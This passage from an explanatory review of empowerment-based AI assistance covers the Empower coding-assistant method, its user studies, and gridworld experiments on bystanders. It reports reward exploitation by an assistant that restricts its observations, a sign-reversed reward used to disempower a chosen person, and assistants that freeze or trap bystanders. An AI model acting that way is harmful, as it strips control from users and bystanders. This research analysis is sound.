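| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR was the only method that clearly beat random assistance in every kitchen. In one example, the assistant ignored a nearly full pot, waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot, and then added another onion. It followed its partner's lead, even though filling the first pot might have produced a meal sooner.

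The method requires the assistant to observe the person's actions, and none of the tests involved real people. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations could exploit the reward. Someone could reverse the sign of the reward to train an agent that takes control away from a chosen person, such as a political opponent.

### An assistant that stops at decisions

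*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to a coding assistant that suggests what to type next. If the next piece of code is predictable, a person who types it has little influence on the program. The assistant should therefore write that piece and stop where the person has a real choice to make. The researchers' method, Empower, needs only existing text:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
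2. Use a language model to calculate how likely each following token is, given the code so far. The model doesn't see the programming problem.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Fine-tune the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

If $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ is the code before the cut and $\hat\pi$ is the language model, the length of the continuation is

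$$i^*=\max\{\,i:\;-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1},\dots,\ell_{n+i}\mid \ell_1,\dots,\ell_n)<\eta\,\}.$$

With $\eta=0.32$, the continuation must have a probability above 80%. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40. The first three together have a probability of 92%, but adding the fourth lowers it to 37%, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

The entropy of a person's next token is an upper bound on the information it can carry about the future, so predictable text must have low empowerment. Unpredictable text can also have low empowerment. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does. Empower doesn't estimate how a choice affects the future, so it will stop at arbitrary choices as well as important ones.

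#### Simulated programmers

The researchers trained three assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. The language model Gemma-3-27B wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only the incorrect ones. They then tested the assistants with a simulated programmer on 554 new problems. In each of up to 50 rounds, the programmer accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens.

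One set of baselines learned to write continuations of a fixed or random length. Another used the untrained assistant, with or without a limit on the length of its suggestions. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the best result from each set.

| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | Fixed or random length | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
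| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every row, although its lead over the untrained Qwen3-8B in the fifth row is within the margin of error. It also came first on a score that deducts for the text a programmer has to read and write. The published results don't include a programmer working alone, so we can't tell from them whether any of these assistants was better than having no assistant.

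The original abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reported an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but in the detailed results only the Llama assistant comes close to that gain. The 2026 conference abstract omits the figure.

#### Eighteen people

In the study with real people, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems, spending 25 minutes without an assistant and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. After a pilot study, the researchers raised $\eta$ to 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as about 6%.

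| Measure | Empower | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the difference in relevance wasn't. Participants accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21. They seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted less. Empower's suggestions were half as long, so the study can't show how much of the preference came from stopping at the right places and how much from brevity.

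Enjoyment is also an imperfect sign of empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, warns that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment. The coding study lasted about an hour and didn't compare how many problems people solved with each assistant.

### Harm to bystanders

Helping one person can take control away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 5-by-5 grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goals, and boxes can block their way. They trained the assistant with PPO either to increase the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead or to help with the goal it inferred the user had. Neither reward included the bystander's interests.

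The researchers say the assistant disempowers the bystander if it leaves the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
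| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's range of 27% to 96% therefore covers two objectives, and the highest figure comes from goal inference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise, much as the file agent might lock out a colleague. The empowerment calculation assumed the bystander would move at random, so it already allowed for the noise and gave the assistant less reason to intervene.

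Assistants rewarded for the user's empowerment hindered the bystander even without freezing anyone. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

These percentages are not estimates of how often real assistants harm bystanders. The program that generated the layouts boxed in the user and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's path, so the bystander often had more empowerment to lose. The definition also counts any loss of empowerment, however small. But the experiment shows that an assistant can harm a bystander without any reward for doing so.

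The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also reduced the user's task reward. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each person's control, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what actions each one can take.

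In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose combining the power of many people into one score that penalises inequality. The agent would favour actions with higher scores but would not always choose the highest-scoring one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also aims to aggregate people's power fairly across a population and over time. Such a score makes the value judgement explicit, but people could still reasonably disagree about how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

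### Why these results don't bear on training stability

Empower involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers selected the training text in advance and fine-tuned each assistant on it once. The assistant never learned from its own attempts, so the self-reinforcing loop behind entropy collapse couldn't start. A successful Empower assistant is therefore not evidence that an empowerment reward would prevent entropy collapse.

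The method also trains the assistant to do what an empowerment bonus would discourage. An Empower assistant learns to write the most predictable next text, so its actions carry little information. An agent rewarded for its own effective empowerment would have to vary its actions in ways that affect what happens next.

Myers and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but with small policies in simple games. They compared rewards and empowerment but didn't measure how often training collapsed with and without the empowerment reward. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, PPO also included an ordinary entropy bonus, so a smooth training curve couldn't be attributed to empowerment alone.
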